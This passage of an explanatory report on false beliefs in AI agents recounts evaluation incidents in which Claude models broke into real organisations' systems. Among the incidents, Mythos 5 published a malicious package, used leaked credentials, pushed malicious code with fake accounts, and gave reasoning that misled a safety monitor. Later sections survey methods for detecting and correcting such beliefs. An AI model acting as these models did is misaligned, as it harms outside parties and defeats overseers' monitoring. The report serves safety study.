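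Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a greater height and succeeded. It used the rock as a step to reach the highest platform on the island, and soon discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces new blocks. Nobody had told it that the note was wrong, and nothing on the island forced it to check. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, which may have made another attempt more likely. An agent with a job to finish would have had less reason to try something its own notes described as impossible.

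## Claude models that took real systems for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed three incidents in which several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during what the models described as an exercise. The mistaken agents described so far in this report wasted time or failed at their tasks.

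All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machines and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the environment did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

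Anthropic started its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation. Many of the other runs may never have brought the model into contact with a real system, so this rate is a poor guide to how often a model that reached one would mistake it for a simulation.

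The search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which brings the total to seven runs. Anthropic reported it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after a wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. The assessment also corrected the July account, which had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. Anthropic now said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Between the two reports, it had replayed records up to a chosen point, questioned the model or changed the evidence it saw, and let it continue.

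### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target without success for about 1,800 actions, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. In all four runs, it broke into the real company's systems and took data.

In all four cases, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it also reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

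Opus 4.7 correctly believed that its target was real but wrongly believed that it had permission to attack it. When Anthropic questioned it at various points during the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. Asked to divide its probability among three explanations, it gave an average of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

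The replays show which belief mattered for its behaviour:

| What Anthropic added to the record | Replays in which the model accessed the company's systems | Replays in which it also made changes, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
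| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference because it only confirmed what the model already believed. The two notices contradicted the model's belief about permission, and the attacks became rare or stopped.

But the model hardly ever looked for such evidence. Its reasoning addressed ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. It could apparently have reached this conclusion unaided, but the questions may also have suggested the answer, since Anthropic found that their wording influenced the replies.

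### How Mythos 5 talked itself out of a correct suspicion

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's database.

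Early in the run, the model wrote, correctly, that its surroundings looked like the real internet, and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine. The year on the systems was also 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

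Both reasons are weak. A model's training data ends before the model is deployed, so any real system will show a later date than the model would expect from that data. A date in 2026 is at least as likely on a real system as in a test, so it is not evidence of a test. In one of Anthropic's later simulated exercises, a Claude model stated the spurious belief behind this reason, arguing that the real year was 2025. Likewise, an unfamiliar certificate authority may be a real one that the model never learned about.

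To measure how biased the model's interpretation was, Anthropic showed each system response from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one response at a time. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only three, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. This comparison exaggerates the bias. The copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access, so they started from a different prior. They also had to give a verdict on every response, whereas the original model had often written nothing about whether a response was real.

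As the run went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, which is harder to excuse. Anthropic cut off the transcript at many points and asked the model about this each time. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later the figure was 15%, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The prompt had not changed and the responses still came from the real internet, so neither is likely to explain the decline.

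The figure jumped back to about 40% after the software summarised the record for the second time. The model's confidence therefore seems to have depended on the text in its context, much of which was its own claims that everything was simulated. Self-delusion, in which a model treats its own output as evidence, could produce this pattern. Anthropic's explanation is that the model favoured interpretations that justified what it was doing, and the decline is consistent with both explanations.

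Two other results fit Anthropic's explanation better. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to 1–2%, although the question contained no new evidence about the target.

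### Whether the false belief caused the attack

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. If it had attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, the evidence should have made attacks rarer. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model.

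But the added evidence may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed. When Anthropic ended such replays by asking the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model said they might in 17% of cases with the added evidence and 10% without it, a difference within the margin of error. If its belief barely changed, that could explain why its behaviour stayed the same.

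A blunter message did change Mythos 5's behaviour. When a line in a system's output stated that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never published the package by the planned route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Merely suspecting that a system was real did not stop it. The false belief explains part of its conduct. The rest is what Anthropic calls recklessness, because even a small chance that a system is real should rule out seriously damaging it, as the earlier calculation for an agent that may be in a test showed.

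The effect of a correction also wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it, even though the reminder was still in its context. Opus 4.7 and the third model showed the same pattern.

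### The model that ran tests

That third model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it, the model ended up on the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it systematically tested whether the internet was real. It deliberated for about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The security certificates it found were genuine, but a well-known public data store seemed to be missing and replies seemed too fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

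The model reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. In the original run, it counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy counted 66%. The hypothesis also contributed to the error, because ordinary signs of reality are not evidence against a perfect replica. The best argument against such a replica is that nobody is likely to have built one, which is a reason to give it a low prior probability and doesn't depend on the model's tests.

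The model then assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated organisation. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, because only the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

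The replays weakened that argument. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It never did so when the company's name was fictitious, and always did when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Believing the situation was real was therefore enough to stop the model, but seeing a real company's name seldom produced that belief.

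The model might still have stopped eventually. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the same misreading persisted from one stretch to the next, the attack could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

When all the evidence showed unambiguously that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real targets, but it always searched for others that might be simulated. Searching many targets can make at least one mistake nearly certain, even if the error rate per target is small. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets in the original run, so if it mistook one real system in 1,000 for a simulated one, it would have found about nine to attack.

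The model kept searching partly because it had no way to give up. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a task that a fault had made impossible, it ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also had no way to give up. It had accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration prevented this, and it went on to break into a third party's machine. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but in 87% of its reasoning steps it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

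### What the false instruction explains

Anthropic argued in July that the models had believed "arguably reasonably" that they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. A model that accepts the instruction that it has no internet access can also infer that the organisers provided everything it can reach, including a real company's website. Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission follows naturally from this premise.

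The instruction helps explain the starting belief, but not why Mythos 5 grew more confident as the run went on, or why its answers depended on who would read them. Even in July, Anthropic said that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, and would probably have alerted a human participant. By September, Anthropic described the models' conduct as misaligned.

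In another incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately enabled internet access for a similar exercise, and Mythos 5 still went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted.

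Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the case in simulated replications. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate did not fall. In Anthropic's replays, an explicit statement had stopped the model, so this result is stronger evidence that it would continue despite a true belief. The results may differ because the model gives less weight to a summary than to a fresh system response, or because the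 exercises differed.

The situation alone does not explain the behaviour either. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced problems in models from several developers. In the original tests, AISI attributed 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

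Other outside commentators focused more on the developers than on the models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote on the day of the July disclosure that such incidents were becoming something of a pattern. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that all four cases came from one partner's evaluations and that the January case went unnoticed until August. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for its own investigation. Two METR publications from the autumn are separate from that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's own report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes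 that METR's November study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is also separate.

### Beliefs about being tested

The incidents were not a controlled comparison, because the models faced different exercises and had different training. Their beliefs are also inferred from their written reasoning and answers to questions, which may not reflect what drove their actions.

Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that something was fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs, and only the people or other parties in it as fake in the other 24%.

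Here, however, the belief was true. A model can be wrong to think it is in a simulation only if it can reach real systems, so no safe test can fully reproduce the error. If the simulation is crude, the model's inference may even be justified. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. The real incidents support this recommendation, because the models involved gave the same justification and were wrong.

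A model that believes it is being tested can also behave better, if it expects somebody to judge its conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, the improvement could disappear when a model believes that nobody is testing it.

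Anthropic suspects that training made its models too ready to assume they are in a simulation, because many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were not real, which was true of those episodes. Such episodes became rarer during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded the habit. Anthropic found no single cause.

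It did find one probable contributor. The final version of Mythos 5 had trained without a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. In simulated tests, it averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. A version that branched off from the same point in training, but trained on a wider range of such exercises, averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.

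The reasoning of Mythos 5 also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself based on a Claude model. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the record of the PyPI attack, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated led it to treat the actions as permitted. With the reasoning removed from the record, the monitor flagged about half.

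## How false beliefs are detected

Anthropic's monitor missed most of the PyPI attack because it relied on the attacking model's description of its surroundings. To detect a false belief, a developer needs evidence besides the agent's own account. The developer can observe how the agent behaves when a fact changes, infer its model of the world from its choices, examine its internal state, or compare its predictions with what happens.

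### Changing one fact and watching the action

The simplest method is to change one fact in a familiar situation and check whether the agent's action changes with it. This requires no access to the agent's internals. The colour-switching test in the T-Maze worked this way, and so did Anthropic's replays with an added notice. The result shows whether the action depends on the fact, but often doesn't show why.

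The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

One explanation is that the agent has the goal of getting the coin and falsely believes it is at the end. Another is that its goal is to reach the end, and it has no false belief. Training could not have settled which goal it learned, because the same behaviour is optimal for both on every training level. A third explanation is that the agent's network never learned to tell a coin from the scenery, even though the coin was visible on the screen. The agent would then have neither a belief about the coin nor a goal that involves it.

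*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour does not rule out any goal. The paper splits an agent into a reward function R, which is what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. False beliefs are part of the planner, along with every other reason an agent might fail to get what it wants. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

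The obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. But three very simple explanations fit every policy:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always outputs π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

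Each explanation requires only a description of π and a few more lines of code. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than these. Under the second explanation, the CoinRun agent wants to do exactly what it does and is never mistaken. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the agent hates coins but always acts against its wishes. Further tests can't distinguish them either, because both predict the same actions in every environment.

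In their work on inferring human preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than these three because it has to specify every bias. They also acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. The problem is milder for a trained agent, since the developer knows the training reward and can rerun the agent in thousands of altered situations. But the developer still needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about goals or rationality that no observation of behaviour can supply.

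For CoinRun, two would go a long way. The first is that the agent acts sensibly given its goal and beliefs. The second is that new information changes its beliefs but leaves its goal alone. Under these assumptions, some tests separate the first two explanations:

| Test | Agent that wants the coin and believes it is at the end | Agent that wants to reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is on a side platform | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
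| The agent first watches, without reward, levels with the coin on a side platform | Goes to the platform | Runs to the end |
| The agent picks up the coin on the way, and the game continues | Has no reason to run on | Runs to the end |

The second test works only on an agent that can learn from what it observes, and the third only on one that detects that it has the coin. A network with fixed weights and no memory might run to the end in all three tests, whatever its goal.

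The second test also resembles Anthropic's replays. In those, Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment just as often after it was given evidence that the internet was real, perhaps because its belief had barely changed. So when an action stays the same, the tester needs to know whether the belief changed.

### Recovering a world model from choices

CoinRun is hard to interpret because the agent's goal and its belief are both unknown. If the tester sets the goal, the agent's choices can reveal its belief. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

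The agent takes a goal as input and pursues it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 90% of the highest achievable probability. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can see which state it is in.

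Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In this procedure, the tester gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways and records which way it chooses. Suppose a robot is to push a sticky door ten times. The tester tells it either to press the left button and then have at most k pushes succeed, or to press the right button and then have more than k succeed. If the robot believes that each push works with probability 0.3, then for k = 2 it gives "at most 2" a probability of 38%, so it presses the right button. For k = 3, it gives "at most 3" a probability of 65%, so it presses the left one. From this switch, the tester can infer that the robot's estimate is between about 0.26 and 0.36. The tester needs to see only the button press, so the robot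 never has to push the door.

The bound shows how much a tester can expect to learn:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.224 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But in the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

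The theorem is awkward to use for detecting false beliefs because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, and so it recovers the true probabilities. An agent with a serious false belief may fail there, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Richens and colleagues therefore describe a variant that assumes only that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether it is right or wrong, and the tester can compare it with how the environment behaves.

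Questions about goals that involve the courtyard gate could reveal that the delivery robot expects an open gate to lock itself one night in five, even if the robot has not been near the gate for a year.

The 2025 theorem requires a fully visible environment, but the robot cannot see the gate from the loading bay. Two later papers extend the theorem to partially visible environments: *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. Goyal and Yadav assume that the tester can put the agent back into the same situation and question it again. They show that an approximate reset is enough, with a small, bounded error, and that resetting greatly reduces the number of trials. Resets are easy for software agents because a tester can save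 and reload their records.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then applied a simplified version of the procedure. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The method can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. The tester must also assume that the agent pursues the goal it was given. If a CoinRun agent took "get the coin" to mean "go to the end", the tester would infer that it believes the coin is at the end, so the method would not distinguish a false belief from a misunderstood goal.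 The number of transition probabilities also grows quickly with the number of states and actions. Twenty states and five actions allow 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 of them, and nobody can list the states of the world in which a language-model agent works.

### Reading beliefs from activations and answers

Probes and questions can reveal an agent's beliefs without requiring researchers to infer them from its behaviour. To build a probe, researchers record a network's activations in many situations where they know the relevant fact, then train a small classifier to predict the fact from the activations. In a new situation, the classifier outputs a probability for each possible value. In the study of belief inertia, researchers instead inserted yes/no questions into the agent's record.

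Okcu and colleagues combined both techniques with an estimate, inferred from the agent's actions, of how much it valued each state. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. For each of the 3,194 decisions they analysed, they probed the model's activations just before it began to reason and again just before it gave its answer.

The main measure is the *belief–action gap*, which is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the agent chose, both calculated from the belief that the probe decodes. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is in square X and a 20% chance that it is in square Y. Moving right is worth 2 from X and 0 from Y, and moving up is worth 1 from either. The expected values are then 1.6 for moving right and 1.0 for moving up. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.6. If it moves right,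 the gap is zero even if it is really in Y, because the error then comes from the belief and not from the choice.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one square off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Probe is right about having the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe is right about the door | 100% | 88.6% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |
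| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

The accuracy figures are for states the probes had not seen in training, and the last two rows cover all decisions. Reasoning made the model's actions fit its decoded beliefs better, but it also made those beliefs harder to decode. The better fit therefore did not come from a clearer representation of the grid.

The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of those values. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so a difference in scale could explain some of the fall. The drop in probe accuracy may also have a harmless cause, since by the end of its reasoning the model is about to name a move and can still look up its position in the map.

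Answers to direct questions also suggest that a wrong move does not always reflect a false belief. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. A tester who saw only the move would have concluded that the model believed the way was clear. In the decisions that Okcu and colleagues questioned, the model's preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but the correctness of its answers about the current state changed in only 14 of those cases. However, there were only three wall collisions, and the answers came from separate runs of the model. When questioned, the model may have used a fact that it did not use in the original decision.

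A probe can detect traces of a fact in a network's activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use them. To find out whether the network uses the fact, researchers have to change how the fact is represented and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

Okcu and colleagues tried this for the choice of action. A probe of the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning could predict fairly well how strongly the model favoured one action. But when they pushed those activations towards a particular action, the model switched to it in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push of the same size. Completely replacing the activations with those from another decision caused the switch in at most 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence to the reasoning that called the second most likely action correct was far more effective. It changed the choice every time when the model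 gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. The model may still use the information the probe found, since other edits to the activations might have worked.

An agent can also make little use of a belief that is written out in full. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models play Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. A separate program tracked the probability of each player's role and showed it to the models. The models' actions matched what these probabilities suggested only about 21% of the time, but the honest side won 39% of games, compared with 20.5% without the program. The honest side gained more when only the werewolves saw the probabilities than when only its own players did, so Gao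 and colleagues do not claim to know why the results improved.

### Why an answer may not report a belief

Asking a language model questions is the easiest way to find out what it believes, provided that it answers honestly. Developers could try to train it to answer honestly, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one broad family of training methods cannot guarantee this.

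An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is what the agent itself considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report and rules a player offside is honest but not truthful. Detecting false beliefs requires honesty. If a delivery robot honestly answers that a gate is locked, anyone who knows that the gate has no lock will see the mistake.

But developers can reward only what they can check. In one of the paper's examples, a model judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. The engineer marks every training example correctly but would miss a cleverly hidden bug. A model that reports what it believes about the code would give the same answers in training, and earn the same reward, as an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what the engineer would believe. Given code with such a bug, the first model would answer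 "incorrect" and the evaluation simulator would answer "correct".

The impossibility theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The developers' feedback depends only on what they can observe, including the agent's answers, and not on its beliefs.
- The evaluator always rewards its own best guess, which is right throughout training but wrong in some situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training.
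- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and the agent is not mistaken about what it directly observes.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all shifts is an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose reward whenever the evaluator is wrong.

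The first theorem shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. Its third assumption is the most doubtful, since real training methods favour some solutions over others. They might favour honesty if reporting its own belief is simpler for an agent than modelling an engineer, but nobody has shown that they do. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether feedback based on a model's internals could help. A probe that learns from human labels may face a similar problem, because "true" and "what a person would call true" fit the labels equally well wherever the person is right. Okcu and colleagues avoided this by taking their labels from the game itself.

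An evaluation simulator could also hide a false belief about something the evaluator knows. Suppose the delivery robot believes the gate is locked but has learned that the staff consider it open. It answers "open" when asked about the gate, but then takes the long way. Comparing the answer with the route would show that something is wrong, but not whether the robot has a false belief or is ignoring a true one.

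### Monitoring prediction errors in deployment

The methods so far require somebody to choose a fact and test it. A monitor can instead run all the time and compare what the agent's world model predicts with what happens. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built one for robots that use a learned world model to avoid accidents. The model works with *latent states*, lists of numbers that summarise what the cameras and other sensors report. At each step:

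1. The world model predicts the next latent state.
2. A second network, the encoder, infers the actual latent state from the new observation. The distance between the two is the prediction error.
3. The monitor uses the errors so far to set a radius that should cover most future ones.
4. It searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the least safe one.
5. If that state falls below a safety threshold, a cautious controller takes over from the robot's normal one.

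The radius adapts as the robot works. In the main tests, Cao and Bansal aimed for 20% of errors to exceed it. The monitor starts with a miss rate of 0.20, which sets the radius at the 80th percentile of past errors. Each error outside the radius lowers this rate by 0.04, so one miss at the starting rate moves the radius to the 84th percentile. Each error inside raises the rate by 0.01. These changes balance when 20% of errors fall outside. A fixed upper limit on the radius excludes states that make no physical sense.

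In a simulated driving test by Cao and Bansal, monitoring prediction error prevented a crash that two other methods failed to prevent. The car's world model had learned from 1,500 drives on a normal surface, and the test added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One of the other methods treats disagreement between several networks' predictions as a warning. The networks had all learned from the normal surface, so their predictions agreed but were wrong. The other method checks whether the robot's estimates of its own safety are consistent from one step to the next. They were consistent because they all came from the same false model. The car crashed with either method. The prediction error, however, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the monitor steered it away from the obstacle in time.

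In one simulated task, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model, the monitor gave the highest success rate. The method based on disagreement had fewer accidents but often stalled. In another task, a real arm threw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, the monitor rescued at least twice as many failing attempts as any other method.

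The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. It limits how often errors exceed the radius, but it does not ensure safety. With the simulated arm's settings, the fraction of errors that exceed the radius over T steps is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T, with a probability of at least 95%. Over 100 steps, that allows up to 47% of errors to exceed the radius. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and a deployment shift can make that assumption false.

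A more basic limitation is that the monitor can miss self-confirming beliefs. Its average error, like the measure of fit in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, gives no weight to actions the agent never takes. If the delivery robot never tries the courtyard, the monitor will never raise an alarm about the gate. If the robot tried the courtyard on 1% of its trips, it would have a 63% chance of going there at least once in 100 trips.

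The car's false belief produced false predictions because its route led into the slippery zone. A monitor that steers a robot away from a suspicious region can keep a false belief from being detected, because it prevents the observations that might show the region to be safe.

A monitor may also stop raising alarms once the agent adapts to the shift. For the agent that attributed a constant bonus to its own effort, a monitor would have detected the change only in the early steps, so developers should keep a record of those first alarms even if the error later disappears.

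The monitor may also miss a false belief because the agent misinterprets its observations. The monitor compares the prediction with the encoder's interpretation of the world, and in Cao and Bansal's system the encoder receives the prediction as well as the observation. If a robot predicts an open gate and its encoder interprets the new lamp's green light as "open", the two agree and the prediction error stays small. A large prediction error also need not mean that the agent has a false belief. In one of the tomato runs, the error rose because the tomato bounced unpredictably in the dustpan.

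### Which method finds which kind of persistence

The methods differ in which of the three kinds of persistence they can detect:

| Method | Evidence never arrives | Agent misreads the evidence | Agent does not keep the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one fact | Yes, if the tester brings the agent to the fact | Yes, if the action changes the wrong way or not at all | Yes, if the tester repeats the test after a memory reset |
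| Recovering a world model | Yes, if the agent pursues the tester's goals competently | Only if the recovered model covers what observations mean | Yes, by comparing the model before and after a reset |
| Probes and questions | Yes, if the belief is readable and the answers are honest | Yes, by reading the belief before and after the evidence | Yes, by reading the belief before and after a reset |
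| Monitoring prediction errors | No | Only while predictions still fail | Only if the agent returns to where its predictions fail |

The delivery robot example shows why the last column needs a deliberate test. A monitor records a surprise on the day the robot finds the gate open, but none on the day after its memory resets, when it takes the long way again. The monitor's record would look the same if the robot had kept the correction. A tester who asks the robot about the gate on both days, or watches its route, would find that it has lost the correction.

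The monitor is the only one of the four that can reveal an error nobody suspected. The others require the tester to think of the gate first, which a tester who shares the robot's assumptions may never do. Testers can choose what to test by listing the actions the agent rarely or never takes, since a monitor provides the least information about those.

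## How false beliefs are corrected

Developers who find a false belief can tell the agent the truth or edit its notes. They can't do this for a belief that nobody suspects, so an agent also needs ways to correct itself. Which method works depends on why the belief has lasted. Visiting the courtyard would help a robot that never goes there, but not one that misreads the lamp.

### Collecting the missing evidence

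The greedy pessimist never tried option B because its Beta(3, 7) prior put B's average payout at 0.3, below the 0.5 it got from A. Several standard procedures would make it try B.

With *random exploration*, the agent ignores its estimates with a small probability and picks an action at random. This works whatever the agent believes, but the agent keeps exploring at the same rate after it has learned everything useful. It also works badly when the evidence is several unusual steps away. Suppose the delivery robot must turn off the road, cross the courtyard and push the gate to reach the evidence. At each step, it picks one of two actions at random 5% of the time. Half of those picks match its habit, so it departs from the habit with probability 0.025 per step and makes all three departures on only one trip in 64,000.

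With *optimism*, the agent judges an option by how good it might plausibly be. In one version, the agent scores each option at step t by the value it believes the option has a 1/t chance of exceeding. The pessimist thinks there is a 9% chance that B is better than A, so it first tries B at step 12, when 1/t has dropped below 9%. If B keeps failing, the agent tries it again at steps 19, 31 and 52. The gaps get longer, but the agent never stops trying B. If it used a fixed probability of 5% instead of 1/t, it would drop B permanently after two failures at the start.

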